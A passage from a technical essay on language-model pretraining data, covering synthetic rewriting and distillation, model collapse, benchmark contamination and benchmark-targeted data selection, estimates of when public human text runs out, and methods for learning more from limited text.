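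From the start, Roberts and colleagues counted the compute used to rewrite text. They fitted a scaling law to small training runs on FinePhrase and its source, FineWeb-Edu, then used it to predict the best proportion of rewritten text for larger runs. Their main measure was Paloma, a collection of 16 kinds of text ranging from Wikipedia to programming code. The best proportion rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 FLOP.

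Much of that rise probably occurs because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as the target model grows. Having SmolLM2 rewrite a token takes nearly six times as much compute as training a 200-million-parameter model on it. For the 22-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained at 10^22 FLOP, rewriting a token takes about 5% as much compute as training on it. Rewriting a third of that model's tokens would have used less than 2% of its compute budget.

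With 32% rewritten text, the large model reached 0.983 bits per byte on Paloma, compared with 1.061 for web text alone, but the gain was uneven. Scores on Wikipedia, newspaper text, academic papers and ordinary web pages in English changed by 0.010 or less, and those on two of the web sources got slightly worse. Programming code accounted for a third of the average gain. SmolLM2 had trained on plenty of code, which FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks, so some of the benefit probably came from text that a developer could have added to the corpus directly. Rewriting also helped less when the starting corpus was DataComp-LM.

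The 10^22 FLOP budget leaves out the compute used to train SmolLM2, which was about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Here too, the additional compute seems small only because someone else has already trained the model and many projects share it.

### Catching up with a model and moving the frontier

Distillation lowers the compute needed to match an existing model, but it can't produce the first model at a new level of ability. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. A distilled model might match its result with a thirtieth of the compute, but distillation with 10^25 FLOP could not match a run 30 times larger, because no teacher exists at that level. Epoch AI gives this as a reason why effective compute stops working as a measure when an estimate includes distilled models.

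The distinction helps explain why small models improve so quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. Developers can use each better frontier model to train a new set of small ones. Users benefit from this progress, but it depends on continued investment in large models, so a forecaster shouldn't project the same rate for the frontier.

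A frontier developer has to find new information elsewhere, and a checker is one source. Imagine a model that solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. If its attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

A checker can pick out the model's successful attempts, and training on them teaches the model to do on the first try what previously took several. Real attempts often repeat the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller than if their errors were independent. The method also needs reliable checks, which are far easier to write for code and mathematics than for history or medical advice. Even a correct answer can come from bad reasoning.

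More thinking time works similarly. A model may answer correctly after a long chain of reasoning but fail when it has to answer immediately, and training a later model on the long answers can reduce the number of steps it needs. Search extends this by trying many partial solutions and continuing the promising ones. Tools add information from outside the model, such as the output of a program or a document it was not trained on.

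Synthetic data and distillation both take compute. If a developer spends 10^25 FLOP on generating candidate training data and another 10^25 on training, the total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Some of the improvement then comes from the extra compute and does not count as software progress.

Rewriting can also help without a stronger model to do it. In a second set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of web text. They trained a rewriting model of the same size as the target on one pass through that text, used 7 million tokens of examples from a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions, and had it restate the corpus. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, mixing in the rewritten text gave a lower loss on Paloma than the best run on the original text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% at a budget of three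 passes over the text to 71% at a budget of 24.

The rewriting model could have learned few new facts from the small set of outside examples, so most of the benefit must have come from seeing the same material in different forms. This is supported by a test in which the 3-billion-parameter model rewrote text for a one-billion-parameter model, and the rewritten text closed at most 22% of the gap between the two sizes at the best mixture. Rewriting helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but on general question answering the original text remained best for the 3-billion-parameter model up to six passes, and for the smallest model at all budgets but one.

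A rewriting model the same size as the model being trained uses more compute than SmolLM2 did. Rewriting a token takes two thirds as much compute as training on it, so when 71% of the training tokens are rewritten, rewriting takes about a third of the total compute. This leaves out training the rewriting model, which would add 4% to the largest budgets and a third to the smallest. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) counts the compute for its whole pipeline, including reinforcement learning for the text generator. Producing the data took 26.7% of all compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion.

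### Model collapse and the limits of synthetic text

Generated text leaves out some rare facts. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is about 37%. If the next model trains only on those documents, it may never learn the fact, and its own output will then lack it too. Over several generations of models, rare material disappears and the text becomes more uniform.

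Shumailov and colleagues showed this decline, known as model collapse, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. Quality fell from one generation to the next, but it fell much less when they kept 10% of the original text in each round.

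The experiment describes a developer who discards most or all of the human text with each generation, which real developers have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple mathematical model, the error stayed below a fixed limit however many generations followed, and their experiments with language models showed no collapse. Keeping the real data therefore protects effectively against collapse, although it doesn't guarantee that the synthetic text is useful.

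Other researchers have argued that even a little synthetic text does harm. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which just 1% degraded a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. Their own larger runs contradict this as a general rule. Adding rewritten text to web text lowered the loss, and in their fitted curves every mixture had a lower lowest-achievable loss than web text alone. Textbook-style text did some of the predicted damage, particularly in small runs. A corpus that was two thirds textbooks did worse than plain web text, while one that was a third textbooks overtook it after about 20 billion tokens. All these models trained on a single generation of synthetic text, so the results are little evidence of what happens over repeated rounds.

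A student model can outperform a model that writes its training text. Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on 10 of Paloma's 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute. It was still behind on code, where most of its useful examples came from SmolLM2. DatologyAI compared four rewriting models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text.

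Lack of variety seems to be a more serious limit. In DatologyAI's longer runs, text rewritten only as questions and answers helped at first, but its advantage levelled off, while a corpus with many formats kept improving on RedPajama. Zeyu Qin and colleagues found in 2025 that synthetic mathematics text stopped giving much benefit at around 300 billion tokens, even though a 123-billion-parameter model had written it.

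How the benefit changes with model size is less clear. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a scaling law to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and projected that paraphrases would stop helping at about 7 billion. The average loss of the 22-billion-parameter run contradicts that projection. But the run's gain on ordinary English web and encyclopedia text was so small that the projection may be roughly right for a corpus already rich in code.

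## Separating broader ability from data aimed at the benchmark

Every data multiplier depends on the test used to measure it. The gain from rewritten text, for example, was largest for code. A corpus full of exam questions may greatly reduce the compute needed to do well on exams without reducing it for anything else.

### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge argues that "high quality" text mostly means text aligned with the tasks developers want models to perform or, more cynically, with the tests they use. He expects that a model the size of GPT-4, trained on GPT-3's corpus enlarged to the size of GPT-4's, would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Nobody released such a model, so outsiders could easily mistake the effect of better data for the effect of scale or algorithms.

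Millidge's main example is the gap between Qwen3 and the similarly built Llama 2. Llama 2 trained mostly on web pages that contained some mathematics and code by chance, while Qwen3 trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge thinks that matching Qwen3 using Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply were unlimited. He also expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam. Nobody tests for this knowledge because nobody needs it, but on such a test the data multiplier from Llama 2's corpus to Qwen3's would be below 1.

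His other evidence is spending on data. He believes most of the revenue of Surge AI and Scale AI, another data-labelling company, came from large AI developers. These developers pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and buy close copies of websites such as Amazon's for AI agents to practise on. He sees the need for so much tailored material as a sign that models still lack a general ability to learn.

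Millidge was arguing from experience, so he proposed an experiment to measure the effect: train models with both 2022 and 2025 recipes on each of several corpora, such as The Pile and Qwen3's training set. He said he would bet heavily that the data matters more than the recipe. Patel and Han ran a similar experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* and found that it did. But their newest corpus was filtered web text, without the synthetic exercises that Millidge considers so important in Qwen3, so his explanation of the gap between Qwen3 and Llama 2 remains untested.

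### Four reasons for a higher score

A new corpus can raise a test score in four ways, which usually leave different traces.

| What the corpus adds | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The test's own questions and answers | The model can recite them, and its score drops on rewritten or newly written questions |
| Practice with the test's format | The lead disappears in another format, or once every model has had the same practice |
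| The test's subject matter | The lead survives new questions and formats but not a change of subject |
| Generally useful text | The lead also appears on unrelated tests and on many kinds of held-out text |

Leaked benchmark questions raise a model's score without improving its ability. Training on the benchmark's format or subject teaches the model a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one. A single corpus can easily contain all of these.

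### Leaked questions

The most direct evidence of a leak is a model that reproduces test items from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks in four base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in its input.

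Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a spelling mistake in the original. It also recited 85% of OpenBookQA, which asks elementary science questions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

The researchers then marked every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. If scores rose by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, roughly as CORE scores did in the DataComp-LM runs, ERNIE's 16.6-point drop would be equivalent to a 46-fold difference in compute. A leak could therefore look like a larger gain from better data than the 12-fold gain in the crossed experiment. The adjustment is harsh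 because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them, but the search may also have missed some leaks.

Most leaks are harder to catch, so researchers often rewrite the questions and check whether scores fall. According to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a 2024 study found accuracy gaps of up to 8% between GSM8K and a freshly written equivalent. Programming agents show larger gaps. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*'s tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

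Such a drop doesn't prove that a model memorised anything, because rewriting can make a question harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that even clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased HellaSwag questions. They therefore compared each model's drop with that of a clean Llama 2 model. The method worked well on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, which on average dropped 18.7 points more than the clean model. Models trained only on a benchmark's official practice questions dropped by almost the same amount as the clean model.

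Xiao and Cheng then examined 47 public models, mostly from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, on four benchmarks. When they replaced the original questions with paraphrases, the ranking barely changed, and no model moved more than three places. Leaks had inflated most models' scores by similar amounts.

Leaked benchmark questions are more likely to distort a data multiplier than a leaderboard. Their effect cancels out only when both models trained on them, and a newer corpus is usually more likely to contain them than an older one. OpenWebText, from 2019, can't contain questions from MMLU, which came out in 2020, but a later web crawl might.

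Testing a model on newly written questions can fail to reveal contamination by semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem as a test question in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They searched all the post-training data but only 1% of the pretraining text, and still found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. No single decontamination method they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

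They also measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning three models on 10,000 examples. In one version, 500 of the examples were semantic duplicates of questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data, was 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning on clean examples. The models had become better at MuSR questions in general, so testing them on fresh questions of the same type would not have revealed the problem.

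It is harder to say whether the models had become better at reasoning. Olmo 3 didn't improve on a related test of detective puzzles, but its score was close to chance, and one of the other models improved a little. Practice on one programming benchmark clearly carried over to another. In a separate experiment, training Olmo 3 on duplicates of MBPP problems raised its HumanEval score from 55% to 67%.

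### Practice with the type of question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, measured how much of a generation's progress came from practice of this kind. They tested 56 base models and fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

A is accuracy, C is training compute, r is the score from guessing, and c_e is the logarithm of the compute at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal compute. Above the guessing level, θ/α is the logarithm of their compute multiplier.

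Newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the remaining lead was small and not statistically significant. On these two tests, the apparent progress in performance for a given amount of compute was one-sixth as large after the extra training.

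Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from its lettered answer options. The lead disappeared when the researchers used the cloze format, which has no lettered options. Newer models also had no significant lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in that format, but they gained a large one when the same questions had lettered options. They had apparently become better at picking a letter without knowing much more.

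The study also includes a case similar to Millidge's example. Qwen 1.5, whose developers had put instructions and answers into its pretraining data, looked far more efficient than Llama 2. After the same task-specific training, the two model families had nearly the same scores for a given amount of compute.

The data gain was real, because adding the mathematics practice is itself a change of data. The practice contained 200 million tokens, a tiny addition to a pretraining corpus. The result therefore supports Millidge's claim that well-targeted text can replace a great deal of compute, but it is little evidence that the newer corpora made models more capable in general.

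The equal scores may also hide some efficiency gain. Newer models tended to train on more tokens than the compute-optimal amount, which should have put them at a disadvantage. Llama 3 8B still came close to Llama 2 70B, a much larger model that took similar compute to train.

### How a filter acquires a target

A developer can aim a corpus at a benchmark without including any test questions. Developers usually choose a filter by trying several, training a small model on the data each one selects, and keeping the filter whose model scores best on a set of benchmarks. After a few rounds, the corpus is tuned to those benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that some "higher quality" corpora simply contain more text resembling the test tasks. They point to DCLM-Baseline, whose filter selects pages similar to a popular post-training dataset.

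Developers also tend to use the same tests. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) evaluates its selections on six benchmarks. Four of them are among the ten that the Apple researchers used for BETR, which openly selects pages resembling benchmark questions. Several of those ten are also in the OLMES suite. Any advantage from fitting these tests could therefore appear in multiple studies.

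*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* examines performance on other tests by comparing two data selections in the study's longest runs, one aimed at the ten standard benchmarks and the other at 39 different ones.

| Selection | Average on the ten tests | Average on the other 39 |
|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the other 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
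| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

BETR targeted at the ten standard tests scores 1.7 points higher than DCLM's classifier on those tests but 2.1 points lower on the other 39. Its compute multiplier over DCLM's classifier would therefore be above 1 on the first set and below 1 on the second. Leaked test questions don't explain the result. In smaller runs, removing text that overlapped with test questions changed the average by only 0.2 points, and targeting practice questions worked as well as targeting the test questions.

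Narrower targets have larger effects. Selecting pages that resembled HellaSwag questions gave the best HellaSwag score, 61.5, but an MMLU score of 28.7, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. Targeting all ten tests gave 59.9 on HellaSwag and 48.9 on MMLU.

Automation could strengthen this effect by speeding up each round of trial and selection. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) lists several recent projects in which AI agents choose training data and are scored on the resulting model's benchmark results. Its own version requires agents to improve performance in several domains at once and adds separate benchmarks to check whether the gains generalise.

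### Why the discount may be modest

Aiming data at a task is a sensible way to build a product. People want models that can write code and answer science questions, and they lose little if the model knows less about old spam. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this approach to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where the organisers did not ban the practice. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that benchmark gains are illusory, and acknowledge that developers might reasonably try to cover every common task in training instead of relying on models to generalise.

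Models do transfer some of what they learn, as the HumanEval result showed. Data selected to target 39 benchmarks also led to slightly better results than DCLM's classifier on the ten tests that were not targeted. In smaller runs, results on those ten tests did not improve when the target was widened from one benchmark to five, but they did improve when more were added. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks that tuning for benchmarks should make people slightly more sceptical of fast software progress, "but not by that much". His reason is that models generalise to some extent, though he wishes he could be more precise.

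Ho's judgement is reasonable for a rate based on dozens of varied benchmarks, but much less reasonable for one based on two or three. The sixfold reduction on MMLU and GSM8K is large. The right discount also depends on the question being asked. A company choosing a corpus for a coding assistant needs little or no discount on a gain in coding, provided the gain doesn't come from leaked test questions. A forecaster who wants to know whether models are getting better at unfamiliar research needs a larger discount.

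### Checking a data multiplier

An experimenter can find out how far a data gain extends by adding some checks to the crossed design:

1. **Fix the corpora first.** The experimenter should settle on both corpora before choosing the tests, and preferably have someone else choose them. For a public corpus, the safest tests are ones that appeared after its release, since its developers can't have used them to tune a filter.
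2. **Look for leaks.** Both models should take the original questions, paraphrases and newly written equivalents. If the new corpus's model drops from 60 to 52 on the rewritten questions and the old corpus's model drops from 45 to 42, only the extra 5 points are suspicious. Newly written questions are necessary because a corpus may contain paraphrases of the test. Xiao and Cheng found that their comparison with paraphrases missed such leaks, while newly written questions revealed them.
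3. **Equalise practice.** Scores before and after the same short fine-tuning show how much of the gain came from familiarity with the task. A second format, such as cloze, helps to separate knowledge from skill at multiple choice.
4. **Use unrelated tests.** Programming, science, reading and common sense should each have at least two tests, including one that filter developers rarely use. Both models need to score well above guessing, or a lack of improvement means little.
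5. **Measure prediction of held-out text.** *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compares base models by how well they compress newly published text, which is a measure of how well they predict it. New text can't be in either corpus. The experimenter should report code, news, fiction and scientific papers separately.
6. **Report a range.** Each test needs its own data and recipe multipliers, measured at the same compute level.

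The data share can vary widely with the benchmark used. BETR's savings on Nemotron-CC's pool range from 1.8× on WinoGrande to 10.4× on ARC Easy. Combined with the crossed experiment's recipe multiplier of 3.7, these savings would give data shares from 31% to 64%. Measuring the recipe multiplier separately on each test could widen or narrow that range, since a new architecture may not help equally on all of them.

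## Estimating how much human text can still give

Most of the data gains measured so far came from pages that people had already put on the web. Developers can run out of new text to train on, and they can also run out of gains from choosing better among the text they have. These are separate limits, though discussions of a "data wall" often treat them as one. A stricter filter eases one and worsens the other, because it gets more out of each token but leaves fewer tokens to use.

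### Why selection from a fixed pool runs out

In a hypothetical pool of text, a tenth of the tokens are worth 3 units each, two fifths are worth 1 and the remaining half are worth 0.2, for an average of 0.8. A perfect filter that kept only the best tenth would raise the average value per token by 3 / 0.8, or 3.75×, the most any filter could achieve on that pool. If today's filter draws half its text from the best tier and half from the middle one, its selection averages 2 units, a gain of 2.5×. Future filters could then multiply that gain by at most 1.5 in total.

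Real pools must have a ceiling of this kind, because a filter can only select text that already exists. Forethought calls it a human-quality ceiling. Filtering removes text far below the level of the best human work, but it can't add anything better than that work.

Nobody knows how much training could gain from the best possible selection of human text. The value of a page depends on the other pages in the training set, since a tenth explanation of photosynthesis adds less than the first. It also depends on the size of the model, the length of the run and the choice of test. Trying every selection is impossible, because there are more than 10^139 ways to choose 100 pages from 1,000 and testing each one means training a model. Experiments can therefore measure only the filters tried so far, which gives a lower bound on the maximum gain.

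That lower bound has been rising. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) considered data selection unpromising. They cited one experiment in which pruning helped less than tripling the dataset and another in which selection helped about as much as 20% more data. They reasoned that the benefit can't exceed what a developer gains by removing pages that make the model worse. Later filters did much better. BETR's compute saving over using no classifier reached 4.7× on the pool from which DCLM-Baseline was drawn.

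Both views can be right, because one concerns a shortage of compute and the other a shortage of text. Replacing a less useful page with a better one saves compute, even if the original page did no harm. But when text is scarce, there are no unused good pages to swap in, so only removing harmful text helps. Most of the data multiplier measured in curation experiments is saved compute, which does little to make the supply of text last longer.

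### The stock and its exhaustion dates

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They began with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index and multiplied by the average amount of plain text on a Common Crawl page, about 7,000 bytes. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Accounting for the uncertainty in each number gave them a median of 510 trillion. They made similar estimates for other stocks.

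| Stock, before any adjustment for quality or repetition | Median estimate, in tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Images | 300 trillion | None given |
| Video | 1,350 trillion | None given |

Two adjustments turn the 510 trillion into an effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They then allowed for several passes over the same text, which they treated as worth roughly three to five times as much as one pass. With a usable fifth and a threefold gain from repetition, for example, the result is

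$$510 \times 0.2 \times 3 \approx 300 \text{ trillion}$$

The 300 trillion figure includes repeated passes over about 100 trillion distinct tokens, so a developer who planned to make several passes over 300 trillion would be counting the repetition twice. The figure also assumes a fairly loose filter. A filter as strict as the complete DCLM-Baseline pipeline, which kept 2.1% of Mohri and colleagues' raw crawl, would leave only about 11 trillion distinct tokens from the indexed web.

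For demand, Villalobos and colleagues started from the largest corpora of 2024, typically around 10 trillion tokens, and used two projections. One continued the historical growth of about 2.4× a year. The other worked out how many tokens a compute-optimal run would need as compute grows:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

They gave the two equal weight and found that a single run would use the whole stock in 2028 at the median, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Training smaller models on more text would use up the stock sooner, by 2027 at five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters and by 2025 at a hundred times the ratio.

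These dates depend heavily on what counts as usable text. In 2022 the same group predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It assumed a stock of about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between web text and curated sources such as books and papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated sources, which raised the estimate about fivefold. They also found that models could repeat text without much harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. These findings moved the forecast by four years, though the amount of text hardly changed.

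Corpora disclosed since then roughly match the projection, which grows 2.4× a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. In 2025, Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3, some of it synthetic, and Moonshot reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2. If corpora grew at the same rate from Qwen3's size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2027.

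The developers of the largest closed models seldom publish corpus sizes, so outsiders have to infer them from compute. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest current training runs use 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would use about 41 trillion tokens. At 600, it would use about 220 trillion, which is within the interval for the whole stock of human text. How close developers are to the limit therefore depends mainly on their ratio of tokens to parameters, which they do not disclose.

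Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report that Google DeepMind commissioned, puts recent dataset growth slightly higher, at 2.7× a year. Epoch AI expects that human text might run out by 2030 but that data as a whole won't, because synthetic and multimodal data can fill the gap. It also projects training runs with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. If developers kept the same ratio of tokens to parameters, those runs would need about 32 times as many tokens. A corpus of Qwen3's size would then grow to more than 1,100 trillion tokens, above the top of the interval for the stock of human text.

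Running out of new human text would not stop progress at once, because developers could still train larger models on the text they have. Using a simple calculation based on the Chinchilla formula, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could improve performance as much as increasing compute up to 100-fold would with unlimited text. Beyond that point, performance levels off. The larger models also take more compute to train and run than models that reach the same performance with more text.

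### Closed platforms, training bans and machine-written pages

Not all text on the web is available for AI training. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, put pages behind a login or forbid AI training in their terms of use. Blocking a crawler mostly affects new pages, since it doesn't delete copies developers already have. A licence restriction can affect more text if a court or a cautious company applies it to old copies too.

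The problem is worse for languages with little open text. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English. The Chinese platforms WeChat and Douyin don't share their data with outside developers, and publishers have begun banning AI training. If 1.3% of the indexed web were Chinese, that would be under 7 trillion tokens before filtering. China's National Data Administration has responded with a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 in fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance.

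Machine-written pages also reduce the human part of the stock. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that one in ten pages in a random sample of 10,000 from July 2026 showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. The wider study used the detector Open Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third.

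The figure for recent pages is less certain than the one-in-ten figure, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these pages aren't a random subset of the web. Dolezal and colleagues found a similar share, 35%, in a separate study of Internet Archive data. The detector also mislabels some human-written pages as AI-written and some AI-written pages as human-written.

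Losing a tenth of the pages matters little for an estimate whose interval spans a factor of ten. The effect on growth is larger. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year, and if models write a third of the new pages, human text grows more slowly still. The exhaustion date would barely change, though, because even 10% growth is tiny next to demand that more than doubles every year. Recent human text is harder for developers to find, because a page about events in 2026 is much more likely to be machine-written than a page from 2016. Choosing pages by type of site helps a little. In the 2026 samples, signs of AI authorship appeared on around a tenth of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

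### Books, private archives and other media

A library of 100 million books, each 100,000 words long, would hold about 12.5 trillion tokens, which is less than Llama 3's corpus. The value of books would have to come from knowledge that the web lacks. Test scores may not show this value, since adding curated sources lowered DCLM-Baseline's score on general questions.

Private text is far more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding both to the indexed web would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. They also doubt that developers will get to use this text. Training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy, the text is probably worse than ordinary web pages, and competing companies hold it in separate collections.

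The stock estimate already includes languages other than English. A developer that has trained only on English can roughly double its supply of text by adding them, but most large developers did this long ago.

At about 30 tokens for an image or a second of video, the stocks of images and video in the table come to 1,650 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues nonetheless conclude that these stocks aren't large enough to prevent a bottleneck. It's also unclear how much a language model learns about a subject like contract law from a token of video. The evidence they cite for transfer between media shows some benefit from an even mix of text and another medium, but it doesn't establish how much text a token of the other medium can replace, so the stocks can't be properly added together.

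### Paid experts and training environments

Paying people to write general text would be very expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is thousands of dollars per million tokens.

The same price can be reasonable for text that teaches a missing skill. The web contains many finished financial models but few records of how an analyst builds one. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to produce such demonstrations for Project Mercury, one of Forethought's examples of new supply. Scale AI has likewise moved from crowdsourced work towards experts with credentials. These purchases improve the coverage of the training data but add a negligible number of tokens to a stock of trillions, so token count is the wrong measure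 of their value.

Reinforcement learning environments provide more training per hour of human work. An environment consists of a task, a setting in which the model can act, and an automatic check on the result. The startup Mechanize builds environments from existing software, which the model has to reproduce. If a model attempts one human-made task 1,000 times and writes 10,000 tokens each time, that task yields 10 million tokens of practice. Epoch AI therefore expects that human-provided data could grow much more slowly than compute without limiting this kind of training.

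How far reinforcement learning environments relieve the shortage depends on how well the skills learned in them transfer. Forethought judges that what models learn from reinforcement learning still generalises only to a fairly limited extent. If that continues, automating a complicated job could require separate data for most of its parts, perhaps from recordings of people's screens. But environments can take a model beyond the quality of the best human text, which filtering can't do, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Training in them uses a lot of compute and happens in post-training, so the gains don't appear in pretraining experiments.

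### Learning more from the same text

The remaining option is to train differently on existing text. Research on this measures the data saving, which is the factor by which a method cuts the distinct text needed to reach a given loss, however much compute the method uses. The data saving is easy to confuse with the data multiplier, which measures a saving of compute.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but allowed any amount of training. The standard approach of making more passes over the text and using larger models soon stopped working. Even with the number of passes tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it was memorising the text. The best loss from this approach was 3.75.

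Much stronger weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual setting, fixed this. As the models grew, loss then fell steadily towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The standard approach would need 2.29 times as much text to reach that loss.

Kim and colleagues next trained ensembles, which are groups of models that start from different random settings and whose predictions are averaged. Each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They also trained an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, which gave a data saving of 3.75×, and projected a saving of 5.17× for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size.

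An ensemble is awkward to use because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model on a mixture of that text and the original. This model, an eighth of the ensemble's size, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The research company Q Labs runs a contest on this problem called Slowrun. It reverses the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun by giving contestants unlimited time and compute but only 100 million tokens of FineWeb text. The lowest loss wins. In March, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (Q Labs, 2026) reported a tenfold data saving from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total. In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised the saving to 12.9×. Its method saves many copies of a model during training, teaches each new copy partly from the previous one, and learns how much weight to give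 each copy's predictions.

| Method | Distinct text | Data saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size (projected) | 200 million tokens | 2.29× | Standard training with tuned repetition |
| Five models with strong weight decay | 200 million | 3.75× | Standard training with tuned repetition |
| Unlimited ensemble (projected) | 200 million | 5.17× | Standard training with tuned repetition |
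| Eight models, 256 passes in total | 100 million | 10× | nanochat reference runs |
| q0, 256 passes | 100 million | 12× | nanochat reference runs |
| q0, 960 passes | 100 million | 12.9× | nanochat reference runs |

The Slowrun figures look much better than those of Kim and colleagues partly because the comparison is easier. Slowrun converts a loss into an amount of text by finding how many tokens the nanochat reference models needed to reach it. Mandal and colleagues report that one ordinary pass over the 100 million tokens, with their own model and settings, matches the reference at about 230 million tokens. Four ordinary passes match it at 400 million. The tenfold saving therefore breaks down into roughly 2.3× from a better model recipe, 1.7× from ordinary repetition and 2.5× from the ensemble and its many extra passes. Only the last factor resembles Kim and colleagues' result.

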